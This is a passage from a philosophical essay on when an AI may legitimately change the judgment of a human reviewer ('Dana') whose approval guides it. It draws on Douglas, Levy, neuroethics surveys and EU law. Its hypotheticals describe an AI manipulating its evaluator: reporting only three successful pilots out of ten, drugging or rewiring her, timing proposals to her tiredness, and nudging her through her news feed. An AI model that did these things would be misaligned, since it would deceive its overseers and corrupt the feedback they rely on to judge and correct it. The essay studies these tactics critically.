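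Renzo's account also has trouble with the rewiring. Renzo's manipulator exploits a person's capacity to reason and needs her to use it, but an AI can rewire Dana without her reasoning. *Enslaving Minds* (2025) likewise treats direct modification of the brain as something that can disrespect a person's mental autonomy without being manipulation. Philosophers built these theories to explain cases like con artists and guilt trips, so it would be surprising if they also covered direct changes to the brain.

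Some philosophers add that pressure short of coercion can be manipulative, as when a doctor lets a patient see that refusing a drug will cause displeasure. If an AI resubmitted a rejected proposal forty times, Dana might approve it more because she was worn out than because the proposal was good.

### Douglas's right against mental interference

In *Protecting Minds* (2026), Douglas uses a different category, mental interference, and argues that people have a moral right against it, much like their right against interference with their bodies. According to the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *New open access book 'Protecting Minds'* (2026), the right protects people against actions that significantly change their mental states through processes that don't respond to the reasons for or against the change.

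Take Dana's belief that a proposed study has too few participants. The reasons for or against changing it are facts about the study, such as the size of the effect it is meant to detect. If the AI shows her a calculation and she is thinking clearly, her belief will change only if the calculation holds up. If the AI instead uses an electrode to change her belief, the process is reason-insensitive, because the belief would change regardless of those facts.

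The clearest violations are neurointerventions without consent, which change a person's mental states by physically altering the brain. But the definition doesn't require physical means. Douglas also counts subliminal images and some uses of conditioning, such as loot boxes, which are computer-game prizes with random contents. A loot box can strengthen a player's desire to keep playing without making the game any more worth playing.

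Douglas gives two arguments for the right. One relies on a series of cases, which the 2024 article discusses in detail. In one, Lucien feels gloomy and refuses to see a counsellor. While he sleeps, his housemate attaches electrodes to his head and runs a small current through the mood centres of his brain. Lucien feels better for a week. Douglas thinks the housemate has wronged Lucien, and asks how.

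The fact that Lucien never had the chance to refuse doesn't by itself explain his complaint, because people compliment strangers on their clothes without asking first, and the strangers have no complaint. A right to refuse seems to depend on some deeper right that the action would violate without consent. Douglas looks for that deeper right by changing the case repeatedly, removing one possible explanation each time.

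Douglas considers three explanations of why the housemate's stimulation wrongs Lucien, and tests each by changing the case. The first is that the stimulation reduced Lucien's control over his own mood, but it still seems wrong if a brain tumour had already put his gloom beyond his control. The second is that it made his mood the product of someone else's interference, but it still seems wrong if a barista had already been spiking his coffee with a gloom-inducing drug. The third is that it interfered with his rational or autonomous thought. To test this, Douglas supposes that the barista's drug causes only wordless dreams of drifting clouds, which Lucien never remembers, and that the stimulation makes those dreams slightly less gloomy. He thinks the housemate still wrongs Lucien, at least mildly.

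Interference with Lucien's body explains part of this. Douglas then imagines a current that changes Lucien's brain by a similar amount but doesn't affect his mind. That seems a less serious wrong, or a different kind of wrong, so bodily interference can't be the whole explanation, and a right against mental interference explains the rest.

This is an inference to the best explanation, and it is only as strong as our reactions to increasingly strange cases. A reader who thinks the unwanted electrodes are the only thing wrong with brightening a forgotten dream has no reason to accept the conclusion. Douglas's other argument avoids these cases by starting from self-ownership. If we own ourselves, then we own our minds, and this ownership implies a right against interference with them. But many philosophers doubt that people own themselves in the way they own a bicycle.

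The 2024 article defended the right only against purely physical influences, but it ended with a case that challenged that limit. The housemate plays a buzzing sound while Lucien sleeps, knowing that he associates it with some good news, and it cheers up his dream. This also looks like interference, even though the association is a mental process. That seems to be because the influence is insensitive to reasons, since the sound would cheer Lucien whether or not he had anything to be cheerful about.

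### Limits of the right, and the problem of nudges

The right gives other people a duty that stronger considerations can outweigh. In the 2024 article, Douglas allows that trivial interferences may not violate it, just as switching on a light doesn't violate anyone's right over their body even though photons strike their eyes. A person can also waive the right by consenting, or forfeit it. Wearing perfume on a date is a harder case. It may arouse attraction without engaging the other person's reason, and the effect may not be trivial, but it hardly seems wrong. Douglas left this problem for a fuller theory.

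How serious an interference is may depend on how important the altered mental state is. In The Page 99 Test's *Thomas Douglas's "Protecting Minds"* (2026), Douglas imagines slipping a mood-boosting drug into someone's coffee. Over the following days, partly because of the better mood, the victim develops a passion for model trains. Douglas is unsure whether that further change makes the original interference worse. For Dana, the further change matters most. A slightly better mood is minor in itself, but an AI optimizing for higher ratings would improve Dana's mood for its effect on those ratings.

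Nudges are harder to classify. A nudge steers people's choices without forcing them or removing options, for example by putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria. In *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity*, Douglas and Forsberg (2021) defended such a right, and *Persuasive Technology and computational manipulation* reports that they counted nudging as mental interference. In the 2024 article, however, Douglas placed framing effects in a large grey area. *The Right to Mental Autonomy* takes the stricter view that people have a right to form their attitudes in light of reasons, and that nudges violate this right when they give no reasons.

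Under the definition in *Protecting Minds*, the answer depends on how a particular nudge works. Suppose the AI's review form has "approve" already ticked. Dana might leave it ticked because she takes it as a sign that other reviewers were satisfied, which is a reason, though perhaps a bad one. Or she might leave it because changing it takes effort. So the same box can influence one reviewer through a reason-sensitive process and another through a reason-insensitive one.

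The fact that every form needs some layout doesn't justify the ticked box. The encyclopedia answers this argument with the example of a man on a crowded subway train who can't avoid bumping into other passengers, but who uses the crush to push a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. The unavoidable bumping doesn't excuse the push. Likewise, an AI has to open its report with something, but that doesn't justify opening with whatever best hides the report's weaknesses.

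### Sorting the eight influences

Reason-insensitivity separates the argument from the rewiring, but it puts some welcome influences on the wrong side.

| Influence on Dana | Does the process respond to reasons? |
|---|---|
| Sound argument | Yes |
| Course of study | Mostly |
| Night's sleep | No |
| Cup of coffee | No |
| Psychotherapy | Partly |
| Antidepressant | No |
| Mood-regulating implant | No |
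| Rewiring | No |

Some kinds of psychotherapy bypass a person's reason more than others. A cognitive therapist may ask Dana to test a gloomy belief against the evidence. A therapist who treats a phobia by repeated exposure relies partly on her fear fading with practice, which can happen even if she always knew there was no danger.

Sleep and coffee are as insensitive to reasons as the rewiring. Sleep restores Dana's attention whether or not there is anything worth attending to. Douglas's theory can accommodate this, since Dana usually chooses to sleep and drink coffee, and nobody violates her rights when she does. But the theory is about when someone wrongs Dana, not when her approval is worth having. If she willingly took a drug that made her love every proposal, nobody would have wronged her, but the AI would learn nothing from her ratings.

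The criterion also misses tampering that works through a person's reason, as arguments that are true but selective can do. Sunstein (2025), in *Manipulation*, describes a seller who stresses that a house has needed no repairs for ten years, although it will clearly need plenty within six months. The seller has not lied, and the buyer reaches a false belief by reasoning from a fact.

Some invented numbers show how badly this can mislead a careful reviewer. Suppose a pilot study succeeds 70% of the time if the idea behind it is good and 40% of the time if it is bad, and Dana starts out thinking that good and bad are equally likely. The AI reports three successful pilots. If she takes those to be all the pilots it ran, the probability that the idea is good is

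0.7³ ÷ (0.7³ + 0.4³) ≈ 84%.

In fact, the AI ran ten pilots, and the other seven failed. Given all ten, the probability is

(0.7³ × 0.3⁷) ÷ (0.7³ × 0.3⁷ + 0.4³ × 0.6⁷) ≈ 4%.

Every result the AI reported was true, and Dana made no error in her calculation. Her approval is bad guidance because the AI chose what she would reason about.

The persuader may even be sincere. *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (2025) considers someone who believes a thesis is true and justified but knows of other accurate information on the subject. An AI in that position might leave out the failed pilots because it sincerely thinks they are unrepresentative and expects Dana to give them too much weight. Mitchell and Douglas (2024), in *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online*, argue that even rational persuasion can be wrong unless something outweighs the wrong, and that online platforms are especially conducive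 to such wrongful persuasion. An influence can therefore work through Dana's reason and still be tampering in the sense that matters here.

### Capacity and verdict

Sleep and coffee improve Dana's capacity to judge, but her verdict still depends on the proposal. One way to repair the rule is to let the AI improve that capacity by any means, including reason-insensitive ones, but let it change a particular verdict only by giving her reasons. To handle the house seller's case, the rule must also require that the reasons be a fair selection of the relevant ones.

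This test sorts several cases correctly. The argument passes because it changes a verdict by giving reasons. Sleep passes because it helps the evaluator recognise good proposals and reject bad ones. Coffee mostly passes, if experiments are right that it makes people more responsive to strong arguments. The rewiring fails because it fixes the verdict in advance. The course of study passes if it teaches statistics in general, but not if the AI designed it to teach her only about the mistakes in its competitors' proposals.

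The rule can't yet classify therapy, the antidepressant or the implant, because nobody has measured whether they make people better at telling good work from bad. It's also unclear how the rule would classify a drug like citalopram, which might make Dana give more weight to harm without changing how well she works out what each experiment involved.

A drug that lifts her mood and so raises every score causes more trouble. Write Dana's score for a proposal as

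score = *b* + *s* × quality + error,

where *b* is her general leniency and *s* is how strongly she responds to quality. Sleep makes the errors smaller and may raise *s*, while the mood drug raises only *b*. Suppose *s* is 1, there are no errors, and the drug adds 2 points to every score. Proposals that deserve 3, 5 and 7 now get 5, 7 and 9.

On one view, the drug has done no damage. Dana still puts the proposals in the right order, so an AI that uses her scores only to choose among them would choose the same one as before. Anyone who knew about the drug could subtract 2 from each score to recover the original.

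Dana's ranking of the proposals remains good guidance, but the drug does damage wherever the level of her scores matters. If a proposal needs a 6 to go ahead, the middle one now passes when it should have failed. If the scale stops at 10, proposals that deserve 8, 9 and 10 all get 10, and her scores no longer separate the best work from the merely good. And if the AI compares the 7 it got with the drug to the 5 it got without it, it learns that drugging Dana raises its score as much as making a proposal two points better.

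The same 2 points could also be a correction. Suppose depression had led Dana to score everything 2 points too low. An antidepressant that raised every score by 2 would then bring her scores to what the proposals deserved. We couldn't tell recovery from tampering by looking only at the change in her scores. We would need an independent way of knowing what the proposals deserved, and if we always had that, we wouldn't need Dana to score them.

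The AI could also change Dana's mood without a drug. Sunstein recounts a 2012 experiment in which Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week. Users who saw fewer negative posts wrote fewer negative posts themselves, and those who saw fewer positive posts wrote fewer positive ones. The effects were very small, but an AI that chose Dana's morning news could shift her mood a little with true stories. Each story would give her a good reason to be cheerful, though about something other than the proposal.

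An influence that only ever improves Dana's capacity to judge can still bias her approval if the AI controls when she gets it. In the invented figures for her reviews of 50 good and 50 bad proposals, she approved 55 in all whether she was tired or rested. Suppose the AI books its good proposals for the morning after a full night's sleep and its bad ones for late in the evening. She then approves 45 good ones, as she does when rested, and 20 bad ones, as she does when tired, for a total of 65. Each night's sleep makes her a better judge and the AI has said nothing misleading about any proposal, but the timetable corrupts her approval. The rule must therefore apply to the AI's whole pattern of influence, including what it withholds, which makes it hard to ignore the AI's reasons for acting.

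### How European law words the ban

Legislators have had to draw a similar line in words that a court can apply. Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the technique is meant to materially distort people's behaviour, or does so, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause someone significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

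The article thus combines hidden influence and trickery with a test of whether the technique impairs a person's ability to decide. The European Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI practices, published in February 2025, exclude lawful persuasion from the ban. In lawful persuasion, which can include appeals to emotion, a system is open about what it is doing, gives accurate information and leaves people able to weigh it. The guidelines also exclude manipulation that is unlikely to cause significant harm, such as a therapeutic chatbot's use of subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The Act's preamble separately protects lawful medical treatment, including psychological treatment, and ordinary advertising that complies with the law.

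The harm condition makes sense in a law that protects the public, but harm is a poor guide to whether an evaluator's approval is reliable. Zohny, Lyreskog and colleagues, in *The Mystery of Mental Integrity* (2023), point out that sincere words from a loved one, such as "you are a disappointment", can devastate a person without violating any right. An honest report that Dana's favourite theory is wrong might hurt her and improve her judgment. An AI that flattered her into approving a hundred dull, harmless studies would probably not break Article 5(1)(a), but her approval would no longer help identify which studies were worth doing.

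## Does acting directly on the brain cross the line?

Many people would let an AI say anything honest to Dana but wouldn't let it act directly on her brain. On this view, words are fair because they reach her through her eyes and ears, and a current from an electrode is tampering because it doesn't. This rule is easier to apply than one that asks whether a process responds to reasons. We may need to know a lot about Dana's psychology to answer that question, but anyone can check whether a wire goes into her head.

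One contributor to an AI alignment forum wrote that a change in someone's values is illegitimate if something breached the boundary between that person and the outside world to cause it. On this view, surgery that rearranges the brain breaches the boundary. So does a drug such as heroin, which crosses the blood–brain barrier, the lining that keeps most substances in the blood out of the brain.

The same contributor immediately saw that antidepressants are a problem for this rule. They also act inside the brain and can change what a person values, so anyone who calls every such change illegitimate would have to reject them as a treatment for depression. The rule also puts Dana's coffee in the same category as heroin, because caffeine crosses the blood-brain barrier too.

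### Drawing the boundary with a Markov blanket

Other writers have tried to make the boundary precise. *Agent membranes and causal distance* gives the skin as an example and suggests that, ideally, all influence between a person and her surroundings passes through such a boundary. It proposes to describe the boundary as a Markov blanket, a term from statistics. A set of variables is a Markov blanket around Dana's mind if, once we know their values, facts about the outside world tell us nothing more about what is going on inside. With *M* for her mind, *B* for the boundary and *E* for everything outside,

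P(*M* | *B*, *E*) = P(*M* | *B*).

*Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* measures a breach of a boundary, which it calls a blanket, by how much information infiltrates across it. Suppose the AI tosses a coin. On heads it sends a magnetic pulse through Dana's skull that cheers her up, and on tails it does nothing. Let the blanket be the signals from her sense organs, and suppose she can't feel the pulse. Those signals are the same either way, so they don't reveal whether the AI has cheered her up, but the coin does, which means one bit of information has infiltrated. If the AI told her a joke on heads instead, her ears would register it. Knowing how the coin landed would then add nothing to what the signals reveal, so the infiltration would be zero.

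This test handles sleep better than a test based on reasons does, because sleep restores Dana mostly from within. But it can't separate coffee from a drug that makes her love every proposal. If the boundary is the signals from her senses, both infiltrate, since she can't taste how much caffeine is in the coffee. If the boundary is her skin and the lining of her gut, neither infiltrates, because a full description of the boundary includes every molecule of caffeine or the drug that passes through it.

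The same goes for the magnetic pulse, because a full description of Dana's scalp would include the field passing through it. Any physical influence has to cross the space between the AI and her neurons, so if we draw a closed boundary and describe it in enough detail, nothing gets through without being part of that description. For the answer to be useful, someone has to choose which channels make up the boundary, which means deciding beforehand which ways of reaching Dana are acceptable. Even then, an AI that lied to her would have an infiltration of zero, because the lie would reach her through her hearing, which is one of the chosen channels.

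*Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* reports a more technical doubt. If the variables describe small regions of space and time, a blanket can't easily follow a moving person. The regions that contain Dana's skin while she sits at her desk contain only air once she gets up. Defenders reply that a blanket only needs the right statistical independence and doesn't have to be a fixed set of places, though one admits to having no full answer.

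The boundary may even extend beyond the body. *How to determine the boundaries of the mind* uses the same mathematics to argue that the mind has nested boundaries, which sometimes include objects around the person. If Dana keeps her reviewing criteria in a notebook, the notebook might then count as part of her mind. In that case, an AI that altered a line in it would breach the boundary without acting directly on her brain.

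### Levy's parity principle

The philosopher Neil Levy thinks the means of changing a mind are morally irrelevant, and that what matters is how the change affects the person. He calls this the parity principle. In *The presumption against direct manipulation*, a chapter of the 2007 book *Neuroethics*, he offers it as an alternative to what he calls the presumption in favour of traditional means of changing minds, and examines the objections behind that presumption. An argument changes Dana's brain, just as a pill does, so the fact that a pill changes her brain can't by itself be an objection to it.

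*Against Strong Ethical Parity* (Heinrichs, 2017) describes a strong and a weak version of Levy's ethical parity principle. The strong version holds that the mind extends into things people use for thinking, such as notebooks, so altering those things is ethically on a par with altering the brain, other things being equal. The weak version makes no claim about where the mind is. It treats the two alterations alike only as far as our reasons for objecting to one also apply to the other.

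Heinrichs objects that the strong version depends on the unstated premise that everything that contributes to the working of a mind deserves equal protection. Otto, a character in a thought experiment, relies on a notebook because his memory is failing. The strong version seems to imply that taking the notebook is as bad as destroying the part of his brain that lets him remember to use it, and Heinrichs doubts this. *Neuroethics and the Ethical Parity Principle* (2014) also rejects the strong version and substantially modifies the weak one.

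The weak version is enough for Dana's case. Suppose drugging her is bad because she would then approve poor proposals. If a forged page in her notebook would lead her to approve the same proposals, the forgery is as bad as the drug in that respect.

Levy defended the principle in a talk described in the Uehiro Centre's *Cognitive Enhancement*. He imagined making someone more individualistic either by getting them to read the complete works of Ayn Rand, a novelist who championed individualism, or by performing a small brain operation while they slept. He held that the person has the same level of control in both cases. *Cognitive Enhancement* disputes this because a reader can stop halfway and decide that individualism is wrong. A commenter answered that a reader who stops hasn't become more individualistic, so the two cases no longer have the same result and the principle doesn't apply.

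The commenter is right about the principle, but the chance to stop still matters to anyone who relies on Dana's approval. Suppose the AI wants her to adopt a new way of judging proposals, which is equally likely to be good or bad, and teaches it to her in ten sessions. If the new way is bad, she has a 20% chance in each session of seeing why and dropping it. If it is good, she has a 2% chance in each session of dropping it by mistake. The probability that she completes the course and adopts it is

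0.98¹⁰ ≈ 82% if it is good, and 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11% if it is bad.

So if she adopts it, the probability that it is good is 0.82 ÷ (0.82 + 0.11) ≈ 88%. An overnight operation could leave her with the same views, but the probability would still be 50%. Her agreement is stronger evidence after the course because she could have refused, and comparing only the end results leaves this out.

### Direct or indirect, active or passive

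The legal scholars Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel argue that it matters how an intervention changes the brain. An indirect intervention, such as a speech, reaches Dana through her senses, and her own psychological processes then shape its effect. A direct intervention, such as a pill, bypasses those processes, so she has less control over the result and it reflects less of who she is. Arguments and pills both alter neurons, but this is consistent with the distinction, which concerns how the change comes about.

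Bublitz and Merkel's own examples show that the route by which an influence reaches the brain can't be all that matters. According to Douglas and Forsberg, these examples of interference with the mind include a restaurant that spikes drinks with an appetite stimulant, the covert use of an implanted electrode, and an online shop that uses subliminal images. The images enter through the eyes, but like the electrode, they influence people without giving them a chance to think about the influence. Levy replies to Bublitz and Merkel that influences people do process psychologically can damage their control just as much, and that some direct interventions are morally unproblematic.

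Farah Focquaert and Maartje Schermer offer a compromise, discussed in The Brains Blog's *Neuroethics Symposium on Focquaert & Schermer*. They think directness matters only to the extent that it reflects how actively the person takes part in the change. Cognitive behavioural therapy is active because the patient has to work at it over time, whereas deep brain stimulation is passive because she has to do very little. They worry that passive interventions are more likely to change people radically, or in ways they don't notice, and leave them with traits that don't fit the rest of their personality. Schermer adds that passive interventions are easier to force on someone.

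The commentators at the symposium weren't convinced. Bublitz pointed out that patients can reflect on the effects of a drug, just as they can on the effects of therapy. Elizabeth Shaw thought the chance to reflect rationally mattered more than activity. Simon Gaus observed that yoga and moral education are both active, yet people often aren't aware enough of their influence to reflect on it. Focquaert and Schermer answered that activity is a matter of degree. They place drugs between therapy and brain stimulation because drugs leave more room for reflection than stimulation does. They count subliminal messages as completely passive.

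The effort Dana puts into a change is a poor guide to whether her approval is worth having afterwards. A night's sleep takes no effort and makes her a better reviewer. A cult that worshipped the AI could have her study, chant and confess for months, and all that effort would leave her useless as a reviewer. Focquaert and Schermer's worry about concealed change is more relevant. If Dana knows that a new medicine has made her more cheerful, she can ask a colleague to check her scores, but if she doesn't know, neither she nor anyone who relies on her has a reason to check.

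### What counts as direct?

People who think directness matters also need to define it. If it means that a device touches the neurons it affects, an implanted electrode is direct, but a magnet held over the scalp isn't. If it means any influence on the nervous system that doesn't go through perception, the magnet counts, but so does Dana's lunch. If it means entering the skull, it includes some devices that only help people hear.

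A cochlear implant, for example, stimulates the hearing nerve through electrodes in the inner ear, inside the bone of the skull. If Dana had one, she would hear spoken arguments through electrical stimulation of a nerve, and nobody would trust her approval less for that reason.

Brain stimulation can also carry a message that the recipient is free to doubt. Jiang and colleagues connected three people so that they could play a game like Tetris together. Two of them told the third whether to rotate a falling block through stimulation of the visual part of the third player's brain, which produced a flash of light without involving the eyes. Some of the signals were deliberately false, so the receiver had to consider whether to believe them.

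We can therefore vary the route separately from Dana's ability to assess what reaches her.

| Route | Dana can assess it | Dana can't assess it |
|---|---|---|
| Through her senses | An argument she reads | A subliminal image that makes her agree |
| Around her senses | The same argument through a cochlear implant | A current that makes her agree |

Dana's approval is worth much more in the left-hand column than in the right-hand one, and the row makes no difference. Coffee is hard to place in the table because she can't assess caffeine as she would an argument, but she can still assess the proposal after drinking the coffee.

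Some philosophers accept that bypassing the senses is harmless in itself, and limit their concern to technologies that bypass reasoning and reliably leave people alienated from their own mental states. Some Parkinson's patients report this alienation during deep brain stimulation, though how often the treatment causes it is disputed. Alienation may be a real harm to a patient, but it would be an unreliable sign of tampering. Dana would feel no alienation after a thorough rewiring, because she would be delighted with her new opinions. She might, however, feel alienated from half of her old opinions after an honest statistics course.

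### Which means of influence do people accept?

The intuition against acting on the brain is still strong, and researchers have tried to measure it. Specker, Schermer and Reiner (2017), in *Public Attitudes Towards Moral Enhancement. Evidence that Means Matter Morally*, asked Americans to imagine a 13-year-old who was bullying another child at school and could join a four-week programme to increase empathy. Half of the versions described a daily pill based on the natural hormone oxytocin, and the other half a daily video game. All versions called the programme safe and effective. The researchers recruited 384 people online and analysed the answers of the 293 who passed a comprehension check.

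Participants rated how good an idea the programme was, from 0 to 100. The game scored 42 points higher than the pill, a very large effect (*d* = 1.38). The gap was about the same when the programme was compulsory for the bully, but it was only 27 points when the programme was compulsory for children whom a test had identified as likely future bullies. Participants were also 39 points more willing to take part in the game themselves than to take the pill. Their support for a compulsory pill was about 13 points higher for someone else's child than for their own.

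Of the 202 reasons participants gave against the programmes, a third were that drugs shouldn't be used in this way. Another 18% were that the programme was superficial, for instance because it treated a symptom and left the cause alone. Many people who read about the pill doubted that it was safe or effective, although the description said it was both. Many who read about the game praised it for those same qualities. Part of the 42-point gap may therefore exist because people didn't believe the description of the pill. The objection that the pill was superficial is closer to Dana's problem, because the people who raised it seemed to want the bully to learn something.

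People don't always care whether an intervention is a drug or a device. *Bottom Up Ethics* describes experiments by Fitz and colleagues in which people were more willing to accept an enhancement that restored an ability than one that raised it above normal, whether the method was a drug or brain stimulation. They also preferred an enhancer that supported a person's effort over one that replaced it. *Moral attitudes and willingness to induce cognitive enhancement and repair* (2018) reports a survey of 894 people, who were more willing to use brain stimulation to repair other people's minds than their own.

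Felsen, Castelo and Reiner (2013), in *Decisional enhancement and autonomy*, tested attitudes to influences that do not act directly on the brain. Their 2,775 respondents from the United States and Canada each read about one programme to improve decisions on eating, shopping, exercise, investing or work. Some read about a programme that worked on conscious thought, such as a cafeteria that displayed the nutritional content of its food. Others read about one that worked subconsciously, such as a cafeteria that put unhealthy food in less convenient places. All respondents rated, on a nine-point scale, how much the programme would draw them to an employer or credit card company that offered it.

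Felsen and colleagues first excluded respondents who had misread the type of influence, including half of those who had read about a subconscious one. The remaining respondents preferred the conscious programme in every setting except work. When the researchers included everyone, the preference was no longer significant for eating (*p* = 0.38) but remained significant for shopping, exercise and investing. The full-sample results are more trustworthy because the researchers had assigned people to descriptions at random, and excluding those who misread them may have left two groups that differed in other ways.

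Both cafeterias influence people through what they see, so acting directly on the brain can't explain the preference. In all five settings, people who saw the programme as working more consciously also expected their decisions under it to be more authentic. They seem to have cared whether they could notice the influence and think about it.

Arad and Rubinstein (2018), in *The People's Perspective on Libertarian-Paternalistic Policies*, found a similar preference in online experiments in three countries. Most participants accepted government nudges, but a substantial share opposed them and would have preferred plain information, even though the nudge was more effective. Some refused to make the choice the government was promoting, although they would otherwise have made it. *American attitudes toward nudges* describes earlier research in which partisan differences over nudges disappeared when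 the descriptions left out the policy goal and the policymaker, though the result depends on which nudges the researchers tested. Opinions about a means of influence can therefore depend on who is using it and for what purpose, and an AI that learned from these opinions might distrust pills without understanding the reasons for that distrust.

### What the law protects

Article 3(1) of the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone "the right to respect for his or her physical and mental integrity". The European Court of Human Rights has held that the right to private life covers a person's psychological integrity. Neither statement specifies which influences on the mind are violations. The law has much clearer rules about the body. In English law, touching someone without consent can be a crime or a civil wrong even if it does no harm. Psychological injury, by contrast,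 counts as "actual bodily harm" only if it amounts to a recognisable psychiatric illness, and courts require expert evidence.

Protecting the body doesn't always protect judgment. Douglas and Forsberg imagine an intruder who injects a sleeping person with a tiny amount of harmless salt water, which violates her bodily integrity but leaves her mind unchanged. They also imagine a housemate who holds magnets just above a sleeping person's scalp to relieve her leg pain, changing what she feels for several days without touching her.

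Douglas and Forsberg give three arguments for a separate legal right to mental integrity, though they don't claim the arguments are decisive. Two resemble Douglas's arguments for a moral right. One is that secretly putting an antidepressant in a customer's coffee seems worse than secretly putting in an asthma medicine, or wrong in a different way. The other is that whatever justifies a right over our bodies seems to justify one over our minds.

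Finally, they argue that technology is making the old protections inadequate. Lawmakers could once assume that nobody could get into another person's mind, or that anyone who tried would have to touch the body first. Magnetic stimulation already makes the second assumption doubtful. So does optogenetics, which uses light to control neurons, usually genetically modified ones, and can sometimes work through the skull. Brain imaging may also make it easier to prove in court that someone's mental state has changed.

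A right to mental integrity need not depend on whether an intervention acts directly on the brain. Douglas and Forsberg doubt that a persuasive argument would violate such a right, but they leave open whether it would cover serving food on smaller plates or the endless newsfeeds that keep people on social media. Those influences reach people through their eyes, so if the law covered them, directness would no longer be the test.

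### Directness as a rule of caution

Acting directly on the brain is only a rough sign of tampering. People have good reasons to be suspicious of it, since an electrode can change Dana's opinion quickly, without her cooperation or knowledge, and without giving her anything to examine. But each of these features can occur without an electrode, and a cochlear implant has none of them. When an intervention is direct but lacks these features, or has them without being direct, the features determine whether her approval is worth having.

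Levy doubts that directness is useful even as a rough sign, because indirect influences currently threaten people's autonomy far more often and more deeply than direct ones do. This is a serious problem for a rule meant to protect Dana from an AI. If the AI communicates with her only in text, a rule against acting directly on her brain forbids nothing the AI can do. It could still report its three successful pilots and leave out the seven failures.

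The rule would be more valuable if the AI could adjust the current in Dana's implant. A small, hidden change might raise her scores for every proposal, and she couldn't easily find out. She would lose little if the AI were forbidden to touch the settings, because her doctors could still adjust them. Such a limit can be worth having even if it sometimes blocks a harmless change, but it doesn't establish which changes make Dana's judgment worse. An antidepressant prescribed by her doctor would act directly on her brain, yet if it lifted a depression that had made her reject good work, her approval would become better guidance.

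## Does the evaluator's consent make an influence legitimate?

Dana's doctor would ask her before prescribing an antidepressant, and a surgeon would ask before fitting an implant. Perhaps the difference between treatment and tampering is her consent. On this view, the AI may change how she judges if and only if she agrees to the change.

Medicine has detailed rules about what counts as consent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a patient's consent is valid if she is capable of making the decision, has enough information and decides voluntarily. Coercion makes consent involuntary, and many bioethicists think an offer so tempting that it impairs her judgment does too. People also consent to things under a particular description, so Dana can agree to a cup of coffee without agreeing to one meant to soften her review.

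How much the AI has to tell the reviewer depends on the standard of disclosure. Doctors once had to disclose only what other doctors customarily mentioned, but American, English and Welsh courts now rely on that standard much less. Two other standards require disclosing what a reasonable patient would want to know, or what this particular patient would want to know given her own values. A reasonable reviewer would want to know that the AI expects a higher score after the coffee.

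### Consent and the eight influences

Medicine requires the most careful consent for the implant, and somewhat less careful consent for the antidepressant and psychotherapy. For small things, a gesture is enough. A patient who sees the needle and holds out her arm has agreed to a blood test. Dana agrees to coffee by picking up the cup, to a course of study by enrolling, and to a night's sleep by going to bed.

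The need for careful consent grows with the risk and impact of an intervention. It also grows when the practitioner has a conflict of interest and works unsupervised, as an AI that gains from Dana's approval does. Although a colleague can hand her a coffee without explanation, the AI should probably explain why it is offering one.

An influence can be legitimate without consent. People don't ask for consent before arguing. Dana agreed to read proposals when she took the job, but she never agreed to hear a stranger at lunch tell her that her favourite statistical test is invalid, and the stranger does nothing wrong by saying so. If the AI needed her permission to argue, she could refuse to hear that she had misread a figure, and her approval would be worth less.

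Consent isn't enough to make an influence legitimate either. Dana could give valid consent to the rewiring, perhaps because she was tired of worrying about her reviews. Her approval afterwards would still be as useless as if she had been rewired without her consent.

Consent helps screen out tampering, because a Dana who cared about her work and understood the rewiring would probably refuse it. Her refusal should count for more than her agreement. In medicine, a patient's refusal of an intervention in her body often stands even when she lacks the information or capacity that valid consent would require. An AI could likewise treat Dana's refusal of any physical change as final, without treating her agreement as sufficient.

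### When the treatment produces the consent

Kiener and Douglas, in *Neural Implants and the TRICK to Autonomy*, imagine a skilled pianist named Victor, whose music has long helped him live with bipolar disorder. On his psychiatrist's advice, he agrees to an implant that detects extreme emotional states and corrects them with small electrical pulses. The implant controls his illness but unexpectedly takes away his passion for music.

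Later the implant starts to make Victor's hands less dexterous. Other treatments would spare them, but he no longer cares about playing, so he consents to keep the implant. In another version, the implant doesn't affect his dexterity, but Victor stops taking a drug that controls a tremor in his hand. He will no longer be able to play well, and he doesn't mind.

In both versions, Victor could pass a standard test of capacity, know all the facts and be free from outside pressure. Kiener and Douglas still think it would be reckless for his doctors simply to accept his decision, because it isn't clear that his indifference to music is an expression of his autonomy. They use the term "consent kinetics" for the forces that act on consent after a patient first gives it, and for the moral implications of those forces. In Victor's case, the implant's psychological effects sustain his consent to one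 treatment and undo his consent to another. Kiener and Douglas recommend several conversations over time, perhaps with the implant weakened or paused.

An implant that made Dana contented would probably make her contented with the implant too. So if the AI asked her every month whether she wanted to keep it, her agreement would be weak evidence that it was good for her or for her reviews. The case also parallels the story of the tremor drug. If Dana has always asked a colleague to check her most important reviews, she might cancel the checks unprompted once the implant has stopped her worrying about mistakes.

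The other letters of TRICK stand for transparency, rationality and irresistibility, ideas that Kiener and Douglas take from the debate about nudges. They think all three matter to autonomy but none is a reliable test of it.

Kiener and Douglas describe Maya, a scientist whose implant predicts and prevents epileptic seizures. Its warnings cause anxiety that leaves her almost as helpless as the seizures do, so she chooses a mode in which it works without telling her. She still knows what the device does in general, which Kiener and Douglas call type transparency, but not when it acts, which they call token transparency. They would always give priority to type transparency and add token transparency only if it increases the patient's autonomy. That may be right for Maya, but anyone who relies on Dana's scores needs to know whether Dana's implant was active during a particular review, even if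 Dana would rather not know.

Robert's case shows how a successful treatment can make someone less rational. He has the same kind of mood implant as Victor and is offered a stressful job far from his family, friends and therapist. Whenever he starts to feel anxious about moving, the implant calms him. He takes the job, and the stress and isolation damage his mental health. Dana's implant could also calm her whenever a dangerous proposal alarmed her. She would have consented to relief from her illness, but she would also lose a feeling that helps her find faults.

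In a final example, Alex, a student with epilepsy, has an implant that gives him a strong urge to rest when a long study session might cause a seizure. The urge is hard to resist, but it serves his goal of staying healthy, and he might not have stopped without it. Kiener and Douglas conclude that such an influence can increase his autonomy overall. An implant that made Dana sleepy whenever she began to miss errors would be just as hard to resist, and it would improve her reviews.

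### Can Dana know what she is agreeing to?

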